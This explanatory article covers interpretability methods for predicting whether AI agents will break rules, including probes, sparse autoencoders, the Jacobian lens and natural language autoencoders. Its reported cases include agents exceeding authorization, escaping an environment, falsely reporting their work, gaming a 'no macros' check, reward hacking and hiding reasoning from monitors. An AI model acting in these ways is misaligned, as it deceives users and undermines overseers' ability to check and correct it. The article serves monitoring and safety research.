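# Can a model's internal representation of a rule predict whether it will follow the rule?

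## What it means for a model to represent a rule and to follow it

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it reads or writes. These carry information about the text, including any instructions and prohibitions in it, and researchers can read part of that information with simple statistical tools. A model can still take an action when its activations carry the information that the action is forbidden. In a growing number of experiments since about 2025, researchers have tested how well activations recorded before a model acts predict whether it will follow a rule, and whether they provide more information about this than the model's own text.

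Most of these experiments study agents, which are language models that can act through software tools: they send messages, edit files, change settings.

### A support ticket and its authorized twin

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a customer-support ticket, and the agent has a rule not to change anything on an account unless the user has approved it. The ticket contains a request to change an account's permissions, which the user has not approved. The agent should write the summary, perhaps mention the request, and leave the permissions alone. In a second version of the task, the ticket, tools and rule are the same, but the user has approved the change. The tool call that would have broken the rule in the first version is now part of the agent's task.

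Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, call such a copy an authorized twin. They built 24 task templates with mock tools, covering data exports, access grants, backups and similar chores, and wrote each in both versions. The versions differ in one fact, such as a policy line, a message from an owner or the status of a ticket. Because they share everything else, including the random seed for the model's sampling, any difference in behaviour or activations comes from that fact. Without the twin, a detector that seems to detect violations may only be detecting permission changes.

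Between the rule at the start of the ticket task and the summary at the end, six things can happen:

1. The activations encode the rule's content.
2. The model registers that the rule applies to the request in the ticket.
3. It classes this permission change as forbidden.
4. It settles on an action.
5. It acts, by calling the tool or leaving it alone.
6. It reports to the user what it did.

"Registers" and "classes" are shorthand for information that someone can find in the activations or the text. Neither word implies that the model is aware of anything. In ordinary speech, "it knew the rule" can cover the first three steps at once, which causes confusion because each of the six steps can occur without the next.

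A model can encode a rule without using it. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) gave small open models pairs of tasks with the same query but different instructions, such as naming an animal's typical colour or saying whether it can fly. They copied the activations at the instruction's last token into a run where a filler token replaced the instruction. The right answer then rose in the model's ranking of possible answers, so the model had built a compact encoding of the instruction by the end of it, before the animal was named. A base model, trained only to continue text, also built such encodings. But Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that the encoding selects how the model processes the query only after instruction tuning, which is later training to follow instructions. Their results are evidence that a model can encode an instruction without using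 it, but they didn't test prohibitions, only instructions that ask for one-word answers. In the ticket case, the agent might encode "change nothing without approval" from the first line of its prompt and never apply it to a request several pages later.

The agent may also recognize that the approval rule governs the request but misjudge the case, for example by mistaking an administrator's name in the ticket for the user's approval. It would then break the rule by error, believing the change was permitted. Such errors are hard to tell from knowing violations using the transcript alone. Fayyazi and colleagues tested four older commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, on a simulated customer-service benchmark. The agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than a day old, before 26% of 227 changes that broke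 policy and before none of 667 allowed changes. They read this as fabrication, and they may be right, but honest mistakes would leave much the same pattern, because an allowed change needs no false fact to look allowed.

Even after classifying the change as forbidden, an agent may read further and reason before deciding whether to make it. Fayyazi and colleagues call a violation informed when the agent has read the decisive fact before acting, and their four open-weight agents committed informed violations in 2% to 13% of episodes. "Informed" means that the fact was in the agent's context. A later section discusses the separate evidence needed to show whether the model also recognised the action as forbidden.

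An agent that has decided to make the change may still not make it, because the tool call fails or a safeguard stops it. When Fayyazi and colleagues intervened on a single turn, the violation often still happened a few turns later, because the agent continued from a context that still supported it.

Finally, the agent can change the permissions and then send a summary that omits or denies the change. Across the four agents, the share of informed violations followed by a false report ranged from 5% to 71%.

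A model can also comply with a rule when early steps are missing, so compliance is poor evidence that the model represented anything. For example, an agent that misses the request because it skims long tickets complies as fully as one that recognises the request and declines it.

### Activations, the residual stream and probes

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it:

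$$h_{\ell+1}(t) = h_\ell(t) + \text{update}_\ell(t)$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$. This vector, which each layer updates, is called the residual stream. (Real models also rescale its numbers along the way, which does not matter here.) Part of each update comes from earlier tokens, so the vector for a word in the ticket can reflect a rule at the top of the prompt. After the last layer, the model uses the vector to choose the next token.

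The vector for a token reflects only that token and the ones before it, so no reading of the activations can reveal how the agent treats a request it has not reached. Fayyazi and colleagues used this as a check. The ticket task and its twin look identical to the agent until the decisive fact appears, so no detector should do better than guessing before then, and none of theirs did.

A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector and returns a score. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

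$$s = w \cdot h_\ell(t) + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from examples with known labels, such as turns in which an agent did or did not break a rule. The next section explains how researchers build probes and other readouts. Researchers also have to choose which layer and token to read. Fayyazi and colleagues read the residual stream at three moments. In the ticket case, these would be right after the agent has read whether the user approved the change, after it has written its reasoning but before it writes the tool call, and just before it writes its report. A score from the first moment measures something different from a score from the second, even if both come from the same model.

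### What a prediction has to specify

The standard measure of such scores is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simpler meaning than its name. Take one case at random in which the event happened and one in which it did not. AUROC is the chance that the detector gives the higher score to the case in which it happened:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr[s^{+} > s^{-}]$$

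with ties counting half. A coin flip gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

If a probe scores two violations at 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-violations at 0.7 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a violation with a non-violation. The violation scores higher in three of those pairs, all except 0.6 and 0.7, so the AUROC is 0.75.

AUROC ignores how common violations are, so it can make a detector look more useful than it is. Suppose violations occur in 2% of episodes, the lowest rate among the four agents above, and a detector flags 90% of violations and 10% of harmless episodes. In 1,000 episodes, it flags 18 of the 20 violations and 98 of the 980 harmless episodes. Fewer than one in six of its flags are correct, though its AUROC would be excellent.

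Pooling different tasks can also mislead. For example, eight of ten ticket tasks might end in a violation, but only two of ten backup tasks. A detector that scores every ticket task 1 and every backup task 0 would have an AUROC of 0.80 over all twenty. Within each type of task its AUROC would be 0.5, because it gives every task of that type the same score and so can't distinguish those that end in a violation from those that don't. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore compare scores only within the same model and task template, and average the results.

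A statement like "a probe predicts violations with an AUROC of 0.9" means little unless it specifies, among other things, which event is being predicted. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) studies an agent that another agent is trying to recruit into breaking a rule. Its text monitors estimate the probability that the forbidden action comes "at any later point in this episode", which is a broader target than the agent's next tool call and harder to predict.

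How well a probe predicts a violation can depend greatly on how long before the event the reading is taken. Fayyazi and colleagues' probe forecast a later violation with an AUROC of 0.58, barely above guessing, right after their agents had read the decisive fact. The AUROC was 0.94 once an agent had finished its reasoning and was about to write the tool call. Part of that increase comes from a change in what is predicted, since the early reading concerns any violation in the rest of the episode and the late one concerns the action the agent is about to take. But a detector that works only at the last moment also can't give early warning.

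The comparison cases matter as much. If the non-violations in the ticket experiment are turns in which the agent reads, searches or writes its summary, a probe can succeed by detecting that a permission change is coming, without any trace of the rule. That shortcut no longer works if the non-violations include the permission change in the authorized twin. In the experiments of Fayyazi and colleagues, the probe beat a trained text classifier by 0.068 in AUROC when both had to tell violations from the agent's other actions. When they had to tell violations from the authorized twin, the text classifier did as well or slightly better. This is unsurprising, because the twin's transcript contains the permission in plain words.

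The remaining baseline is a text baseline, a detector that gets the same information as the probe, but as text. A weak baseline makes any probe look good. *Pre-Crime for Agents* gives its monitors increasing amounts to read. They first see the conversation and the agent's tool calls, then also the results of those calls and text that the agent never posted, and, for one model, the agent's earlier private reasoning as well. A probe reads a vector that may reflect all of this, so a monitor that sees only the conversation is not a fair baseline. If a probe only ties with a fair baseline, that doesn't show that the activations hold information about the agent's next move that the text lacks. The probe can still be worth having because it costs less to run. Fayyazi and colleagues report that their probe-based safeguard costs about a billionth as much as a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning.

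All of this assumes that the agent sometimes breaks the rule and sometimes keeps it. Suppose it always changes permissions when it has approval and never does so without approval. A probe that detects approval will then perfectly predict whether the agent will change permissions. But there are no violations to predict, so we can't compute AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks violations above non-violations. We also can't compute it if the agent always breaks the rule, because there are no non-violations to compare against.

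OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Because GPT-6 Astra never broke the rule in this test, there is no variation in its behavior to predict, however clearly its activations might encode the limits of the task. Researchers who want to study prediction therefore need rules that models follow only some of the time, as GPT-5.6 Sol did here.

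### Why the question became practical in 2026

A clean score on one test did not carry over to the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in late September 2026 after planning to release it in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model would continue with a task without asking the user for permission, sometimes used outside tools even where that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had or had not done. In the support ticket example, these correspond to failures in both the action and the report.

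One of these two failings can change without the other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, after all. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the safety document OpenAI published with the model, which says that it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its account of its work.

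Developers have mostly watched for such behaviour by reading what the model writes, especially its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before it answers or acts. This method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also found the model less prone to violations overall. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. Activations are an obvious candidate, since the model does not write them for a reader.

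Reading a model's internal representations requires access to its weights, and outside researchers do not have the weights of GPT-6.1 Astra. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore ran their experiments on four open-weight models with between 20 and 30 billion parameters. Whether their results hold for the systems that prompted the worry can only be inferred.

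## How a concept is read from a model's activations

Developers have the weights of their own models, and Anthropic has published several studies of what its Claude models represent while they work. These and other studies use methods that differ in where the concept's name comes from. A researcher who trains a probe picks a concept first and then collects examples of it. With the other methods below, the name comes afterwards, from a person, the model's vocabulary or a second language model. With any of these methods, a higher score is not enough evidence that the model registered a change as forbidden.

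### Difference of means and linear probes

The simplest readout compares two averages. Suppose a researcher runs the support-ticket task many times, with the user's approval in half of the runs, and saves the activation at the same layer and token each time. Call the average over the unauthorized runs $\mu_U$ and the average over the authorized runs $\mu_A$. Their difference is a concept direction for "unauthorized":

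$$w = \mu_U - \mu_A$$

To score a new activation $h$, the researcher computes $s = w \cdot h + b$, as with any linear probe, and sets $b$ so that the score is zero halfway between the two averages:

$$b = -\,w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_U + \mu_A)$$

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how this works. Suppose the first number represents the topic of the task and the second represents whether the change is authorized. The authorized runs average (1, 0) and the unauthorized runs average (1, 2), so $w$ is (0, 2) and $b$ is −2. A new activation of (3, 1.5) gets a score of 0 × 3 + 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1. The score is positive, so the probe classifies the case as unauthorized. Geometrically, the activation projects to 1.5 along the direction, past the midpoint between the groups at 1. The new case has an unusual topic, perhaps backups instead of tickets, but this doesn't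 affect the score. Both groups averaged 1 on the first number, so subtracting the averages gave it a weight of 0.

A probe can also be trained, usually by logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible. This is often more accurate than subtracting averages, but it also makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for the concept. With thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred examples, some direction nearly always separates the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy is therefore meaningful only on examples the probe did not train on.

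Researchers can also choose examples so that irrelevant differences average out. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used this method to find directions for concepts that a prompt implies without mentioning, such as China. They averaged the activations over prompts that hinted at China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the implied concepts. No single clue or question appears in all the China prompts, so the direction is unlikely to reflect any particular one.

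If a probe works on new examples, the activations at that layer and token contain information that separates the two groups, and a weighted sum can extract it. This doesn't show that later layers use the information. A probe also measures only the distinction it was trained to detect. For example, a probe trained on authorization wouldn't show whether the agent was treating the whole ticket as a test.

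### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders are a way to look for concepts that nobody has named in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A common version computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i f_i \, d_i$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. Researchers train it on millions of activations from ordinary text to make the following quantity small:

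$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most features are zero on any given token. The result is a short list of numbered features with their strengths.

Someone has to label a feature before its activations can be interpreted. Usually a person or a language model reads the passages on which the feature was most active and writes down what they have in common. Suppose the top passages for one feature are vulnerability reports, warnings about weak passwords and discussions of leaked keys. "Security risk" would be a sensible label, but "access credentials" or "warnings" would also fit. If the feature then becomes active while the agent changes permissions without approval, the cause might be the risk, the subject of permissions, or a cautionary sentence in the ticket, and the label isn't enough to determine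 which. Checking the same feature in the authorized twin could at least rule out the subject.

The same problem affects the best-known use of features on a model that broke rules. The section on model internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers overly aggressive actions and two cover-ups, one of a permissions workaround and one of access to a ground-truth answer. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, earlier versions of the model shut down more jobs than the user had asked for, posted internal code publicly against the user's intent, and escaped a constrained environment and then publicised the exploit. The Institute also reports that Anthropic's tools found features related to concealment,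 strategic manipulation and attempts to avoid suspicion.

These features probably have something to do with the behaviour, and they may show that the model was aware that it was deceiving someone. But a feature labelled "concealment" could be active because the model is hiding an action, because it is working out whether someone might take the action for hiding, or because the task involves hidden files. The feature would indicate a cover-up in the first case but only the topic in the third. Checking the same features during tasks in which the same steps were allowed and nobody was deceived would help tell these cases apart.

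Features can also be missing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to conceal this. For instance, it would add chocolate to recipes because documents in its training data claimed that reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic text yielded features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. So failing to find a feature for a rule is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the rule.

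Researchers can also feed features into a probe, which brings back labels chosen in advance. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, did this for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training objective while violating what its designer intended. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in two ways, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking. Then they ran both versions on the same prompts. For each generated token $t$ at layer $\ell$, their monitor computes

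$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\left(w_\ell \cdot z_{t,\ell} + b_\ell\right)$$

where $z_{t,\ell}$ is a compressed version of the sparse autoencoder features and $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Averaging over tokens and layers gives one score for the whole answer.

The classifier behind the "reward hacking" monitor learned to tell which of the two fine-tuned versions had produced an activation. Using the same prompts for both removes differences in what the user asked, but differences in style between the two sets of training data remain. Every token from the hacking version also counts as a positive example, including harmless ones. Wilhelm and colleagues therefore compared the monitor's output with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. On models that were trained on mixtures of the two datasets and not used to train the monitor, the F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95.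 F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that the monitor catches. This suggests that the monitor tracks behaviour to some extent, but F1 depends heavily on how common hacks are. For example, if four answers in five are hacks, a monitor that flags everything scores 0.89.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens takes its names for concepts from the model's own vocabulary, so nobody has to write labels. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it at Anthropic, and it is based on how an activation affects what the model writes later. A very small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer vector at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final vector changes for a small change in each number at layer $\ell$.

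On a single prompt, this table mixes up what the activation generally disposes the model to say with how this particular text happens to use it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand prompts, all starting tokens $t$ and all later tokens $t'$:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual last step, in which a matrix $W_U$ turns a final-layer vector into one score per vocabulary token:

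$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The result is a ranked list of words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. Each word has its own direction in the residual stream, so reading a word's score amounts to using a linear probe that needs no labelled training examples.

In one example from Gurnee and colleagues, the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, they swapped it for "ant". The method measures how much of the activation lies along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanges the two amounts, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the amounts were 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5. After the swap, the model's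 top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts that require an unspoken middle step like this, the swap made the new answer the model's top prediction in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain a bit of "8", in which case the swap would insert part of the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by about 17% of its depth, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. The method was less reliable in a broader test on countries, months, animals and number words, where it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. None of these tests involved a rule or a forbidden action.

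They also split the probe for China, and similar probes, into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of a probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and this fell to 6% when they held the lens part of the activation fixed, so for this kind of reasoning, most of the probe's effect on the answer comes from the small part that the lens can read.

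Some of a model's computations don't appear in the lens, which matters when using it to check whether a model has registered a rule. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another test, the model broke lines at about the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens, though numbers did appear when it was asked how long a line was. A well-practised habit of leaving permissions alone might also not appear in the lens.

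The case closest to the support ticket comes from an audit of Opus 4.5. An auditing agent told the model to search for whatever it was curious about, and it looked up recent interpretability research. The auditor returned invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model left these results out of its reply and made up research progress instead. At one position in the search results, the top words in the lens included "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had identified them as a prompt injection (text planted in retrieved material to manipulate the model).

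The first half of this is quite convincing. "Injection" is not a word one would expect from a story about a disbanded research team, and it appears next to "prompt", although the lens can only output single tokens, so the reader has to combine the two. The second half goes beyond what the readings show, because Gurnee and colleagues describe no test of whether removing these words changed the reply. As they describe them, the false results also contained claims rather than instructions, so the case is better evidence that a model can recognise suspicious material than that it can recognise an instruction outside its task. The next section compares the lens with other detectors on that harder problem. Recognition did not lead to an honest report here, since the user got invented news and no warning.

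### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express who did what to whom. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, turn an activation into several sentences. They use two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. With $V$ for the verbalizer and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimises

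$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|h - R(V(h))\|^2\,\right]$$

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions and receives more reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

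An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model reading a passage must be "thinking about". The verbalizer's descriptions keep the style of these summaries throughout training, which is part of the reason they can read like a report of someone's thoughts.

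In one example from training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. Descriptions of its activations mentioned someone grading the task and presented the variable as a way to mislead them, but none of this appeared in the model's output. The script alone shows the violation and the false statement. The descriptions add a motive, which is the hardest part to check.

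Their largest test measured how often Opus 4.6 registers that someone is testing it. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript from 16 evaluations, and had a grader read the 50 descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of its descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts in only one evaluation, which gives it the opportunity to blackmail an engineer.

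The 5% threshold comes from 50 transcripts of real coding sessions, of which the method flagged two. The method counts a transcript as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts. Results just above the threshold are therefore weak evidence on their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got better evidence by changing the conditions. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several differences were within noise. It also rose and fell as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction for "this is a test". They conclude that the measure is good for comparing conditions,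 but that a value of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test, partly because 50 tokens from a long response usually miss the sentence where it says so.

### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

A description can be inaccurate and still allow another model to rebuild an activation, because the reconstructor only needs to produce a vector close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their system on a text about Korean historical records. One description falsely stated that the text mentioned a particular source, the Joseon Wangjo Sillok. The error still points to the right topic, Korean court history, which helps the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

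Researchers tested whether better reconstruction means more accurate descriptions by deleting claims from the descriptions one at a time. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that accuracy helps. But deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims help too. The results were noisy enough that the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Perhaps the clearest evidence that better reconstruction doesn't ensure accuracy is that it kept improving during training while the rate of false claims stayed about the same.

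The share of variance explained is also a poor guide to what affects a model's behavior. In the tests with the Jacobian lens, the part of a concept's representation that drove most of the answers made up at most 15% of its variance. A description that explains 70% of an activation's variance could therefore still leave out the few directions that determine whether the agent changes the permissions.

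The two models might also develop a private code, with wording that carries information human readers can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The verbalizer's output might also include information that the activation does not contain. On the model that secretly catered to reward models, the verbalizer produced phrases about known reward-model biases, even though its own training text never mentioned them. Auditing agents that used it could find the root of the problem without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under study, so its weights contained the same hidden objective. It may have read the connection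 between chocolate and reward models from the activation, or it may have recognised the chocolate and supplied the connection from its own weights. The Jacobian lens gives some independent evidence that activations can contain this kind of information. In a model with the same kind of hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even on unrelated prompts such as a multiplication, and they never appeared in a comparison model without the objective.

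Researchers can count a verbalizer's false claims only when they are about the text, because those can be checked against the text itself. The same verbalizer also makes claims about what the model intends or suspects, which nobody can check that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several tokens, because recurring claims about the text were true more often. It is reasonable to hope that the same is true of claims about intentions, but their tests don't establish it.

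### Naming what a readout measures

Each of these methods can respond to something that is only correlated with the concept it is meant to detect. In the two-number example, the probe worked because both groups had the same average topic. Suppose instead that the unauthorized runs all come from ticket tasks and still average (1, 2), but the authorized runs all come from backup tasks and average (3, 0). The direction is now (−2, 2) and $b$ is 2. The activation from before, (3, 1.5), gets a score of −6 + 3 + 2 = −1, so the probe wrongly classes it as authorized because it is about backups.

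The same thing happened with the evaluation-awareness measure. Both coding sessions it flagged were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions mentioned tests because tests were the topic, and the measure counted this as the model recognizing that it was being tested.

Prohibitions pose a special problem because they have to mention what they prohibit. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence while ignoring an unrelated concept. The concept appeared in the lens less often than when they asked the model to concentrate on it, but more often than when they didn't mention it. "Don't think about" suppressed the concept less than "ignore" did. If an agent has the rule "never change permissions", "permissions" may therefore rank high in its lens whether it is about to follow the rule or break it.

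Even a word that looks incriminating, such as "hiding", can come from the prompt. In one test, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the correct one. "Hiding" appeared in the lens when the model called the tool, before the wrong result came back. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a similar episode, in which a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491 and the model reported 491 without comment. Their descriptions of the model's activations mentioned deception only at the token where it wrote its answer. They interpret this as the model registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive.

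Training data can also affect which words appear in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had first learned from documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. As the model began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the lens. Many of these words had already appeared after training on the documents alone, before reinforcement learning, and they still appeared to a lesser degree after later safety training. They are therefore not clear evidence of bad intentions, and might reflect either a disposition that the documents had created or just what the documents were about.

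A concept's score can also depend on where in the text it is measured. In Wilhelm and colleagues' monitor, the average score fell over the course of Llama's reasoning and rose over the course of Qwen's. If violations tend to come late in an episode and the comparison cases come early, this drift will separate them even if the score contains no information about the rule. The layer also matters, because in the last few layers the Jacobian lens mostly shows the next word the model will write.

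The remedy is to compare cases that differ only in the concept. Gurnee and colleagues compare two versions of a message in which a user reports having taken Tylenol and says that all their pain is gone. The versions differ only in the dose, which is 1,000 mg in one and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. They read the lens at the word "is" in the sentence about the pain, after the dose but before any request. With the normal dose, the top words included "safe" and "maximum". With the overdose, they included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. This is hard to explain unless the trained model's activations carried an assessment of the dose.

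Authorized twins do the same for rules. They don't solve the problem completely, because changing a fact also changes the wording. If every authorized ticket contains the phrase "the user has approved this", a probe can learn to detect that phrase rather than the authorization. A researcher can guard against this by varying how approvals are written, including unauthorized tickets where "approved" refers to a different account, and testing the probe on kinds of approval it has never seen.

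## Recognising that an instruction is out of bounds and following it anyway

Suppose a probe gives a high score as the support agent reads the unapproved request, and the agent changes the permissions all the same. It is tempting to conclude that the agent knew the request was out of bounds and went ahead. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A readout of the agent's activations separates instructions outside its task from instructions inside it.
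2. So the model represents the difference.
3. The agent followed an instruction outside its task.
4. So it knew that the instruction was out of bounds and followed it anyway.

It is usually easy to check whether the agent followed an instruction, but harder to show that it recognised the instruction as out of bounds. A probe can separate permitted from out-of-bounds instructions by their wording, length or position rather than by what the task allows. Even if the activations do encode what the task allows, the model may not use that information when it chooses an action. Good average accuracy also doesn't show that the agent recognised and followed an out-of-bounds instruction in the same run, because the agent may have followed exactly those instructions that the probe missed.

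Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, use the term "knowledge-action gap" for cases where a model's activations carry information that its behaviour does not reflect. Their evidence, like most on this question, comes from prompt injections. A planted instruction is outside the user's task by construction, so researchers can label it as out of bounds without interpreting a rule.

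### Presence, recognition and following

Early work treated recognising an out-of-bounds instruction and following it as one event. In *Get My Drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after it processed outside text, and used the shift to detect what they called task drift. But a shift could mean that the text contained an instruction, that the model had recognised the instruction as out of bounds, or that the model was about to follow it.

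Later studies label separately whether an injection is present, whether the model recognises it, and whether the model follows it. A model can recognise an injection and ignore it, or follow it without recognising it. Researchers can check the input for an injection and the output for whether the model followed it, but they can only infer recognition from activations or from what the model writes.

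### What an exposure probe separates

Dong and colleagues trained probes to detect the presence of an injection, which they call exposure. Their agents worked through simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, and some tool results contained injections. The researchers saved the residual stream just before the first new token of each agent turn. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, whatever the agent did next. They trained the probes on eight combinations of task area, system prompt and injection type, and tested them on sixteen combinations in which all three were new.

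The best probe for each of eight open-weight models reached an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979 on this test. Random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. (The researchers picked the best layer using the same test data, which flatters the results a little.)

The models differed far more in how often they followed injections than in how well probes could decode exposure to one. When an injection appeared in a run, it succeeded 24.1% of the time with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, and 0.4% of the time with GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The probes scored 0.976 for Qwen3-8B and about 0.95 for GLM-5.2. A probe's score is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will follow an injection.

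It is also doubtful that these probes separate instructions outside the task from instructions inside it. The negative cases are turns whose latest tool result contains no injection, but those results need not contain any instructions, so a probe could do well by responding to any instruction in retrieved text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file of notices from a landlord and follow the instructions in it. Those instructions are the task, but a probe that responds to any instruction would flag the file even if nobody had tampered with it.

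Dong and colleagues investigated what their probes respond to. They wrote 128 statements about the model's situation, put each to the model as a two-option question at the start of its reasoning, and compared the probability the model gave the statement with the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. The plain statement that a risk of prompt injection was present was not the best match for any of the eight models. For at least those two Qwen models, the probe seems closer to detecting an order in the retrieved text than to detecting that the order is outside the task.

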